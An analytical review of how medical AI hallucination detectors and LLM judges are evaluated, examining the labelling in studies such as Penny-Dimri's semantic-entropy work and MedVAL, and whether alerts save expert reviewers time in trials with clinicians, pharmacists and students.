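Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's marking concealed how well semantic entropy works. Their paper reports the specialists' and GPT-4o's verdicts as percentages, broken down by the number of groups. The counts below are reconstructed from those percentages, on the assumption that each question received one verdict and that the breakdown covers all 105 questions.

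| Number of groups | Questions | Largest group right (specialists) | Largest group right (GPT-4o) | Lowest-perplexity answer right (specialists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 6, 7 or 8 | 31 | 0 | 2 to 9 | 13 to 15 |
| Total | 105 | 22 | 29 to 36 | 36 to 38 |

The specialists accepted the largest group for 22 questions and rejected it for 83. Although 22 is a small number, the higher AUROC is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because the lower end of its interval, 0.91, is far above 0.78.

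The sample seems to have been unusually hard. GPT-4o marked 50% of its answers correct on the full set but at most 34% on the 105 in the sample. That is more than three standard errors below what a random sample should give, and the paper does not explain the gap.

Using the number of groups in place of semantic entropy gives an estimate of the sample's effect on the AUROC. The number of groups has an AUROC of roughly 0.8 with GPT-4o's labels on the 105 questions (between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on how the last 31 questions divide), and about 0.95 with the specialists' labels for the largest group. Most of the rise therefore came from the change of labels rather than the choice of questions.

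Some of this is probably because the specialists marked more accurately than GPT-4o. By the label-error formula, independent errors would reduce an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.76 if the share of "hallucinated" labels that were wrong and the share of "sound" labels that were wrong added up to 0.45. GPT-4o's errors may have been that common, since the specialists rejected at least 28% of the largest groups it accepted.

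But the specialists' labels have problems too. For the 21 questions with one group, all ten answers supposedly meant the same thing, including the lowest-perplexity one. The specialists accepted the group 19 times but the lowest-perplexity answer only 12 times, so they seem to have applied different standards to the two. For the other 84 questions, they accepted the largest group three times and the lowest-perplexity answer about 25 times.

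The reported AUROCs of 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity seem to rest on different labels. When scored against the specialists' verdicts on the lowest-perplexity answer, the number of groups has an AUROC of only about 0.6. The verdict on the largest group is relevant to a system that samples ten answers and returns the most common one, but for a chatbot that generates a single answer, the verdict on that answer matters more.

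The grouped layout also showed the specialists roughly how high the entropy was, and this may have influenced which answers they judged correct. The paper does not report how often two specialists agreed. A stronger test would report this and show each specialist one answer at a time, without the groups.

The result of 0.76 is a more reliable estimate of how semantic entropy performs on such questions, even though it depends on GPT-4o's marking. It comes from a much larger sample, and using four definitions of a correct answer made no statistically significant difference to it.

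### Grouping that succeeded in only 30% of questions

The specialists also checked whether GPT-4o had grouped the answers correctly. A question passed if every group had a distinct meaning and all the answers within a group meant the same thing. Only 30% of questions passed, or about 31 of the 105. If all 21 questions with a single group passed, about ten of the 84 with several groups did.

This definition is strict, since one misplaced answer out of ten counts as a failure. Suppose all ten answers have the same meaning, but the program puts one in a group of its own. The discrete entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, still far below the maximum of 2.30, so the question would probably keep a low rank. The AUROC can therefore stay high even when most of the groupings contain a mistake.

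The errors are more serious for a product with a fixed threshold. Splitting one meaning into several groups raises the entropy and can cause a false flag, while merging different meanings lowers it and can hide a confabulation. The 30% figure does not show whether GPT-4o's grouping tended to cause false flags or misses.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* used a different labelling procedure with questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0 for the entropy calculation, and once more at 0.1 for measuring accuracy. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists marked the answers and referred uncertain cases to them. This saves the radiologists' time, but they never see an answer that the student confidently misjudges.

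### MedVAL's judges against 12 physicians

The detector in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) is an LLM judge that compares a medical text with its source. The judge is called MedVAL, after the method used to train it. Aali and colleagues contrast MedVAL with VeriFact, which retrieves evidence to check each statement.

MedVAL needs no expert labels for training. GPT-4o writes one clean output and one with deliberate errors, at an intended severity δ of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. It then grades both on the same scale. If c is its grade for the clean output and p its grade for the altered one, their consistency is

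M = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] / 6

The program keeps examples with M of at least 0.9 and trains the judge on them. This filter is fairly lenient. If the intended severity is 0.67 and GPT-4o grades the clean output 0 and the altered one 0.33, M is 0.96, so the example passes even though the altered output's grade is a full level too low.

For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, including radiology summaries, answers about medication and Spanish translations of hospital notes. They assigned each output a risk level from 1 (none) to 4 (high), and levels 3 and 4 count as unsafe. The unsafe label therefore differs from a hallucination label, since it includes dangerous omissions and excludes fabricated details that pose little risk. Fabricated claims were the most common error (46%), followed by missing claims (14%).

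The headline result is that the average F1 for detecting unsafe outputs rose from 66% to 83%. This is an average over five models.

| Judge | Sensitivity, before → after | Specificity, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 92% | 96% → 56% | 0.153 → 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 79% | 65% → 79% | 0.688 → 0.804 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 84% | 64% → 75% | 0.800 → 0.823 |
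| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 81% → 83% | 0.809 → 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 86% → 91% | 0.858 → 0.849 |

Llama 3.2 3B, which flagged almost nothing before training, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the average gain. The average F1 of the other models rises from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o, the best judge before training, became slightly worse at separating safe from unsafe outputs but improved from 54.5% to 58.7% at assigning the exact risk level. MedVAL's clearest benefit is therefore that it makes small models, which a hospital can run itself, nearly as accurate as GPT-4o.

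The accuracies in the study imply that about 56% of the outputs were unsafe. At this prevalence, a program that flagged every output would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than the five models' average before training.

### How the deliberate errors affect the result

Unsafe outputs were common because Aali and colleagues deliberately introduced errors. For each test case, they drew one of the four severity levels at random and told the model to write an output with errors of that severity. The physicians graded the outputs without knowing about these instructions. Models did not always follow the instructions and also made errors of their own, so the test contains both requested and natural errors.

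The mixture makes precision and F1 higher than they would be on ordinary outputs. If 10% of outputs were unsafe and the untrained GPT-4o kept its sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 86%, only 40% of its flags would be right, and its F1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.54. Sensitivity and specificity might also differ for natural errors. Separate results for the quarter of outputs with no requested errors would help show whether they do, but the main text doesn't include any.

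The trained judges may also have had an advantage because their training examples were made with the same instructions for adding errors as the test examples. Aali and colleagues reply that the judges also improved on three tasks absent from their training. The gains were therefore not limited to familiar kinds of document, but those tasks used the same instructions too. On MEDEC, a separate test of medical error detection, the gains were smaller. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

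For 190 radiology summaries, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, had a correlation of 0.26 with the physicians' risk grades, compared with 0.83 for the trained GPT-4o. This result supports Janiak and colleagues' criticism of ROUGE.

### Non-inferiority on 90 outputs

One physician alone graded 750 of the 840 outputs. More than one physician graded the other 90, which included 15 from each task. Krippendorff's alpha for those 90 was 0.85 on the four risk levels and 0.75 on safe or unsafe. Agreement on the risk levels was lowest for summaries of patients' questions, with an alpha of 0.56. The trained GPT-4o also had its lowest F1 on that task, at 0.36.

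Aali and colleagues used the 90 outputs to test whether GPT-4o was non-inferior to one physician. They took the physicians' majority grade as the reference and drew one physician's grade at random to represent a single expert. GPT-4o would pass if the lower 95% bound on the difference in F1 (GPT-4o minus physician) was above −0.05. They report that it passed (p < 0.001).

The margin of 0.05 is much stricter than the 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, though the two apply to different measures. The comparison also favours the physician because the majority includes the physician's own grade. But some tasks had only two physicians, and the paper does not explain how it determined the majority when they disagreed.

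The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. An alpha of 0.75 implies that two physicians agree on about 88% of safe-or-unsafe decisions, and a physician should agree even more often with a majority grade that includes their own. GPT-4o matched the physicians on about 85% of all 840 outputs. To reach p < 0.001 on only 90 outputs, it would normally have to outscore the physician by several points. That is possible if majority grades were more accurate than single ones, or if GPT-4o did unusually well on this subset. The main text omits both F1 scores and the interval for their difference, and it does not make clear whether the comparison used GPT-4o before or after training. Without those figures, the claim that a judge can replace one physician has weak support.

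### A judge with the correct answer in hand

In their 2026 study of questions about medical images, Yang and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-27B's judgements of models' reasoning with those of the two evaluators who checked its marking of answers. The researchers divided the reasoning into three stages: describing the image, recalling medical knowledge and combining the two. Qwen3.5-27B and the evaluators judged whether each stage contained a hallucination. The evaluators labelled a tenth of the benchmark's 7,031 questions.

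| Judgement | Kappa between evaluators | Average kappa between judge and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hallucination in the image description | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination in the medical knowledge | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination in the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The gap between the judge and the evaluators was smallest on reasoning, at about 0.02, and largest on final answers, at 0.05. If each question supplied one label, the 95% interval for a stage's kappa is about ±0.05, so these differences could be due to chance.

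The judge compared each answer with the examination's answer and each stage with a reference version by Qwen3.5-Plus, neither of which a detector in a clinic would have. The judge and Qwen3.5-Plus belong to the same model family, as do most of the models they helped to assess. If Qwen3.5-Plus misread an image, the judge could mark a correct description as hallucinated. The evaluators would catch such errors only if they judged the image themselves, and the paper does not report how far they relied on the reference. The kappas support using the judge to label a benchmark, but they do not show how well it would find hallucinations without the examination's answer.

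### Which results can be compared

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 to 2025, so the table also includes two studies from earlier sections that cover newer detectors. One is by Cecil and Freedman, and the other, which is outside medicine, is by Lin and colleagues.

| Study | Detector | Who supplied the labels | Sample | Share hallucinated or unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
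| CH-Wang and colleagues | Probe on Llama 2 13B | Three annotators | About 2,100 responses, three tasks | 28%, 70%, 54% | F1 0.75, 0.94, 0.90 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Semantic entropy, GPT-4 | The researchers | 150 claims | 30% | Higher AUROC than two baselines |
| Penny-Dimri and colleagues | Semantic entropy, GPT-4o | Three specialists | 105 questions | 79% | AUROC 0.97 (0.91 to 1.00) |
| Aali and colleagues | GPT-4o as judge, untrained | 12 physicians | 840 outputs | 56% | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 86% |
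| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B as judge, with reference answers | Two evaluators with medical backgrounds | About 700 questions | Not stated for the sample | Kappa 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Cecil and Freedman | GPT-5 as judge | General practitioners | 834 disputed sections | Mostly erroneous | Precision 82%, recall 67% |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Two experts | 1,161 reviews | 1.7% | 17 of 20 found, precision 85% |

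Comparisons are safest between detectors that the same people checked on the same outputs. CH-Wang and colleagues' probe did better than the other detectors in their study, and in MedVAL, GPT-4o was a better judge than the small models before those models were trained. The F1 scores from the two studies are not comparable, because a detector that flagged everything would score between 0.44 and 0.82 depending on the task.

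Calculated from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the kappa between the untrained GPT-4o in MedVAL and the physicians is about 0.69, compared with 0.87 for Yang and colleagues' judge on final answers. The difference is at least partly due to the tasks, because matching an answer to a known solution is easier than deciding whether a summary is safe, for people as well as for models. Agreement between people was 0.75 in MedVAL and 0.92 in Yang and colleagues' study, and each judge falls short of that by about 0.05. Prevalence does not explain the difference between the judges, since both samples were fairly balanced.

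The AUROC of 0.97 is not comparable with any of these figures, because it depends on how the specialists judged groups of answers. Only Lin and colleagues' sample has a prevalence of hallucinations as low as a reviewer might see in routine use, so the precision measured on it is the most relevant to the reviewer's workload. But the sample contains just 20 hallucinations, and people wrote all the reviews in it.

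## Whether alerts reduce the work of expert reviewers

Experts can use a detector's flags in two ways. They can read only the flagged outputs and accept the rest unread, or they can read every output with the flags shown beside the text. The first way reduces reading, but nobody sees the errors the detector misses. The second saves time only if the flags make reading faster, which only experiments with people can show.

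### Reading only the flagged outputs

In the running example, experts who read only flagged outputs open 215 of 1,000 and never see 20 of the 100 hallucinations. Suppose reading an output takes three minutes and investigating a flag takes two more. Reading everything without a detector takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. Reviewing only the flagged outputs takes 215 × 5 = 1,075 minutes, or about 18 hours. The experts read 78.5% fewer outputs but save only 64% of their time, because each flagged output takes longer to review. If they also read a random 157 of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many hallucinations the detector missed, the total rises to 1,546 minutes and the saving falls to 48%.

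Where 20 misses are too many, the experts can lower the threshold and read more. A simple model shows how much more. It assumes that the scores of hallucinated outputs and those of sound outputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). To catch a share s of the hallucinations at prevalence π, the experts have to read

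share of outputs read = πs + (1 − π) Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d)

A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% imply a d of 1.88 and an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC of 0.825 given earlier was for the flag alone, without the graded score behind it. The table shows how much reading is required at 10% prevalence for this detector, a weaker one and a stronger one.

| AUROC | To catch 80% | To catch 95% | To catch 99% |
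|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 42% | 72% | 89% |
| 0.91 | 22% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.97 | 11% | 23% | 43% |

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Under this model, a team using a detector with that AUROC to catch 95% of hallucinations would still have to read nearly three-quarters of the outputs.

The last few hallucinations take the most reading to find. With the running example's detector, raising the share of hallucinations found from 80% to 95% means reading 247 more outputs to find 15 more hallucinations, or about 16 outputs for each. Going from 95% to 99% means reading another 243 to find four, or about 61 for each. By comparison, a reviewer opening outputs at random would find one hallucination in every ten.

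Real scores can be less favourable than the normal model assumes. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero when a language model repeats the same wrong answer every time. If more than 5% of hallucinated outputs score zero, no threshold above zero catches 95% of them. To reach 95%, the experts also have to read some or all of the outputs that score zero, which the score cannot rank.

Reviewers have only slightly less to read when hallucinations are rarer. With an AUROC of 0.91, catching 95% of hallucinations means reading 42% of the outputs at a prevalence of 2%, compared with 46% at 10%. Reviewers have a fifth as many hallucinations to find at the lower prevalence, but most of what they read is sound outputs to which the detector gave high scores.

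### Work saved over sampling

Researchers who write systematic reviews have a similar problem. They screen thousands of abstracts to find a few relevant studies, and software can rank the abstracts so that people read only the most promising ones. To measure the benefit, they use work saved over sampling (WSS), which compares the software with simply reading fewer abstracts at random:

WSS = share left unread − (1 − sensitivity)

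In the running example, experts leave 78.5% of outputs unread and miss 20% of the hallucinations. Someone who skipped a random 20% of outputs would also miss about 20% of the hallucinations, so only the remaining 58.5 percentage points are due to the detector. A detector with random scores has an expected WSS of 0.

Screening studies often report WSS at a sensitivity of 95%. In the normal model, at 10% prevalence, WSS at that sensitivity is 0.23 for an AUROC of 0.79, 0.49 for 0.91 and 0.72 for 0.97. A perfect detector would reach only 0.86, because the experts would still have to read the hallucinated outputs.

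WSS has three weaknesses as a measure of expert work. It equals (1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it rises slightly as hallucinations become rarer, even though a larger share of the flags are then false. It also counts outputs rather than minutes, and a flagged output may take much longer to review than an ordinary one. Finally, researchers usually calculate it after labelling everything, which means choosing the threshold on the test data.

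The 95% target comes from literature screening, where missing one study may hardly change a review's conclusion. A missed error in a drug dose can harm a patient, so a medical team may need a higher target. The table shows how that would change the amount reviewers have to read.

### Reading everything with flags shown

When experts read all 1,000 outputs, the 215 flags, at two minutes each, add 430 minutes to the original 3,000. The flags therefore save time only if they help experts cut the original reading time by more than about 14%, or 26 seconds per output. At the threshold that catches 95% of hallucinations, there are 462 flags, and the cut has to exceed about 31%.

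Alerts can speed up reading in two ways. A flag may come with evidence, such as the relevant passage from a patient's record, which spares the expert a search. Or the expert may skim outputs that have no flag. Skimming moves the team closer to reading only the flagged outputs, with the same risk of missed errors, even though its official procedure says that someone has read everything. Both effects shorten reading time, so an experiment also has to count the errors that readers miss.

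### Uncertainty displays and lay readers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Their analysis covers 192 online participants who had a university degree and experience with language models but did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Four of these prepared answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

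A quarter of the participants saw the answers without any uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer (output level);
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score (relation level);
- a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability (token level).

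The displays marked words where the model's uncertainty was high. This is close to what a hallucination detector does, but nobody had checked whether the marked words were wrong.

Token-level marking made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% without a display. Agreement with correct answers rose from 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 52% to 57%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and accuracy was 65% compared with 66%. A warning display should help people reject wrong answers, but here they accepted more of them, though the study found no statistically significant difference between the effects on correct and wrong answers.

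With the relation-level diagram, people followed links less often (32% compared with 56%) and did fewer web searches (25% compared with 34%). The size of the drop in link-following is uncertain, because the paper also reports rates of 12% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones with this diagram, which cannot average to 32%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Participants seem to have relied on the model's own indications of uncertainty instead of outside evidence.

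Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly among the four groups. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty estimates were too confident to be useful and that the questions were hard. They chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so a small gain in speed remains possible. The displays also differed in how they calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice.

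### Ranking what to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface designed to show readers who have time for only a few checks where to make them. It highlights doubtful words, sentences and relations between sentences, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each one and how to check it. The ranking comes from a small classifier trained on labels from a language model with web search.

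The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, used language models regularly but knew little about the topics they read about. Each checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Because both interfaces marked suspected errors, the experiment shows the benefit of better alerts over basic ones, but not the benefit of having alerts at all. For each text, participants had to make five checks and then write a note for an imaginary teammate.

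| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 3.8 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. The averages for checks and judgements imply that they were calculated from the logs of 16 participants, not 18, so the estimates are rough. Participants rated mental demand and frustration using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload.

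The participants wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens. About 97% of their checks were on text that contained an error, but only 72.5% of their judgements were right, so they must have misjudged about a quarter of the errors it led them to. Experts might do better, but these participants still had to work out whether each suspicious sentence was actually wrong.

Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors remained in the text after the five checks. This matters because several participants said that the highlights drew their attention away from the unmarked text. One said they would never verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Such trust can save time, but another participant said that U-Lens added work when there was no hurry, because it left them wondering what the unmarked parts contained.

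### Highlights that make an answer look right

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured both how quickly people checked answers and how often they missed errors. Language models put coloured tags around the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used those facts, but did not mark suspected errors. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to decide whether each of ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions was correct. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Models from 2024, such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, wrote the answers.

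| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55% | 72% |

With the highlights, students spent 15 seconds less per answer but accepted 45% of wrong answers, up from 28%. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across about 31 students per group, the improvement on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the increase in accepted wrong answers probably is not.

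Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. Their figures support this when fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. But among 1,000 answers, readers would also accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28, so the higher overall accuracy would not help a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

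The experiment shows that readers can become faster by checking less, and that this change can be missed if only average accuracy is measured. The result does not carry over directly to hallucination flags, because the colour here marked text that came from the question, not text that might be wrong.

### Clinicians working with citations

Trials with professionals are closer to the work of an expert reviewer. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout at Duke Health. The tool answers questions about a patient's records and links every claim to its source passage. Twenty physicians, nurses and other clinical staff from seven specialties each completed ten tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the records alone, in random order.

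The typical task took 6.0 minutes with Scout, including time spent waiting for the model, and 9.7 minutes without it, a 38% reduction. Perceived workload fell by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool the participant had used. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% interval −0.20 to 0.61), so the trial met its condition that quality not fall by more than half a point.

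Scout writes the first draft, and most of the time saved presumably came from not having to search the records. The citations may have made checking quicker, but the trial had no group that received the same drafts without citations. The researchers also did not plant errors in Scout's answers and count how many the clinicians caught, and an average quality score can stay level even if one answer in 50 contains a dangerous mistake. The clinicians rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to uncertainty about how to verify its answers.

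The same study includes a small test of error flags. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, acted as an LLM judge and compared each claim in Scout's answers with the patient's records. It split the answers for five patients into 187 claims and flagged 17. A manual check found that the records supported 11 of these, so nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation. All 170 unflagged claims were sound.

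A reviewer who read only the flagged claims in that sample would have read 9% of all the claims and missed none of the unsupported ones. This is the largest reduction in reading reported in any of these studies, but also one of the least certain. The judge caught all six unsupported claims, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 54%, and the claims come from only five patients.

### Pharmacists reviewing prescriptions

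Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, measured experts' time and missed errors in the same experiment. The errors were in prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, not in text from a language model. Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on the hospital's own server, compared each prescription with the drugs' official package inserts and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Every alert quoted the relevant part of the insert.

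Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other saw the alerts, and they swapped roles after two weeks. Two senior pharmacists had separately assessed the same prescriptions, and a third colleague had settled their disagreements. They judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Alone | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes |
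| Inappropriate prescriptions missed (of 62) | 28 | 1 |
| Appropriate prescriptions rejected (of 151) | 9 | 5 |

For each inappropriate prescription they found, the pharmacists spent about 14.6 minutes reviewing without alerts and 3.9 minutes with them. These times exclude the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed for each prescription, which is reasonable for a measure of expert work because the model had finished before the pharmacists began.

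These are large effects, but they come from only two people with one to two years of experience. Senior pharmacists would probably miss fewer errors without alerts and so gain less from them. The intervals in the paper treat the 213 prescriptions as the sample, so they reflect little of the variation between pharmacists. The sample also contained no dangerous drug interactions, although most of the model's remaining hallucinations were about interactions.

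The model raised alerts on 77 prescriptions, including all 62 inappropriate ones. The pharmacists accepted 66 alerts and rejected 66 prescriptions in total (61 rightly and five wrongly), which means they found no problem in any of the 136 prescriptions without an alert. There may have been nothing to find, but when working alone they had wrongly rejected nine appropriate prescriptions, so some of the change may come from less scrutiny.

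The review times are consistent with this explanation. If the 77 prescriptions with alerts had each taken the usual 2.33 minutes, only 26 seconds would have been left for each of the others. The actual difference between the two groups was probably smaller, since review with alerts was quicker for all 213 prescriptions and, with the inserts quoted, the pharmacists did not have to search. The article gives only one average for all prescriptions, so readers cannot distinguish faster checking from skimming.

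The study also weakens the running example's assumption that experts who read every output would find all 100 hallucinations, including the 20 that the detector misses. Readers who found 55%, as these pharmacists did on their own, would find 55. If they instead read only the 215 flagged outputs and accepted correct flags as reliably as the pharmacists did (61 of 62), they would find about 79, in little more than a third of the time.

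Cancer specialists also miss many errors. In a study by Peter May and colleagues, described in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), they found an average of 47.8% of the errors that the researchers had inserted into simulated discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and o4-mini found 87.8%, while Gemma 3 27B, a model that a hospital can run itself, found only 35.6%. May and colleagues conclude that such models could substantially reduce clinicians' workload. But the specialists and the models worked separately, and the article gives no reviewing times or count of false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the models' help would save specialists work.

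### A rule for skipping review

Aali and colleagues, who developed the MedVAL judge, attach an instruction to each of its four risk grades. Expert review is unnecessary at level 1, optional at level 2, and required at level 3. At level 4, an expert must rewrite the text. A hospital that followed this rule would be using the first of the two ways to save work, because the judge's grades would determine which outputs physicians never see.

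The study tests the judge's grades against those of physicians but does not test the rule. The published sensitivity and specificity are for the boundary between levels 2 and 3, so they cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous outputs the judge would place at level 1. They can be used to estimate what would happen if a hospital also skipped review of level 2 outputs. If 10% of 1,000 outputs were unsafe, GPT-4o before MedVAL training would send about 210 to physicians and let 16 unsafe ones through. After training, it would send about 164 and let 21 through, which means 46 fewer reviews but five more unsafe outputs reaching patients. These estimates assume that the judge performs as well on ordinary outputs as on a test set full of deliberate errors.

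To test the rule, physicians could review every output in one group and only the outputs at levels 2 to 4 in another, while an independent panel checks both groups for errors. The panel would need to check the level 1 outputs most closely, because no physician would review them in the second group.

### False alarms

Reviewers who see too many false alarms may develop alert fatigue and start dismissing alerts without reading them. This harms accuracy as well as wasting time. If reviewers in the running example dismissed a random fifth of the flags unread, they would catch 64 hallucinations instead of 80, even though the detector had not changed.

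The prescription study was a mild test of this danger because 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate, so about four in five alerts were correct. The junior pharmacists dismissed ten of the 15 false alarms and only one correct alert, which suggests they were still evaluating alerts individually after about 100 prescriptions each. The senior pharmacists reviewed the five false alarms that the juniors had accepted and decided that three had been right, though by then they knew which prescriptions someone had flagged.

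Routine work would be harder. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 35% of the same system's alerts would be correct, with roughly 50 correct alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 prescriptions. Some detectors that Lin and colleagues tested on peer reviews were far worse, with about 19 false flags for every correct one. A two-session experiment cannot show whether experts stay attentive for months at such rates.

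Designers can show fewer alerts by raising the threshold, but this removes some correct alerts along with the false alarms. Ranking keeps the weaker alerts available and lets reviewers decide how far down the list to go. In the U-Lens study, participants complained that the simpler interface marked too many sentences. They wasted more than a third of their checks with it, compared with less than 3% when they used a ranked list of specific doubts.

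Another response is to make false alarms quick to dismiss. A pharmacist who sees the wording of the package insert next to the alert can reject a mistaken one in seconds. In the break-even calculation, cutting the time spent on a flag from two minutes to 30 seconds lowers the required speed-up from 14% to under 4%. But explanations can add reading. Eight of the 18 U-Lens participants said that the explanations contained too much information or repeated themselves.

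### Trusting the silence

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of a flag as proof that a text is sound. The prescription study could not measure this because the model had flagged every prescription that the senior pharmacists judged inappropriate. The pharmacists could have ignored every unflagged prescription without missing an inappropriate one.

If the model had caught only 80% of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions and the pharmacists had again rejected nothing without an alert, they would have found about 49, still well above the 34 they found alone. Relying fully on alerts would leave them worse off only if the model's sensitivity fell below about 56%. An imperfect detector can therefore help even reviewers who trust it too much, if they would otherwise miss many errors. A reviewer who finds 90% of errors unaided would find fewer by relying on the 80% model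 in the same way.

Sensitivity also varies by type of error. If a detector detects wrong doses well but misses drug interactions, and reviewers stop looking for interactions, they can catch more errors overall while missing the most dangerous ones. A trial would have to report missed errors by type and severity to show this.

Liu and colleagues recommend that pharmacists still review every prescription in full, and that hospitals train them about over-reliance and regularly audit prescriptions without alerts. Audits measure over-reliance but require the reading time calculated above. Full review prevents it, but would eliminate any part of the 52% time saving that came from skimming.

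Under a stricter arrangement, experts record their own judgement before seeing the flags, so the absence of a flag cannot influence their first reading. In the running example, this takes the original 3,000 minutes plus 430 for the flags, 14% more than working without a detector. If the experts find 55% of hallucinations alone, the detector catches 80%, and their misses are independent, together they would catch 91%.
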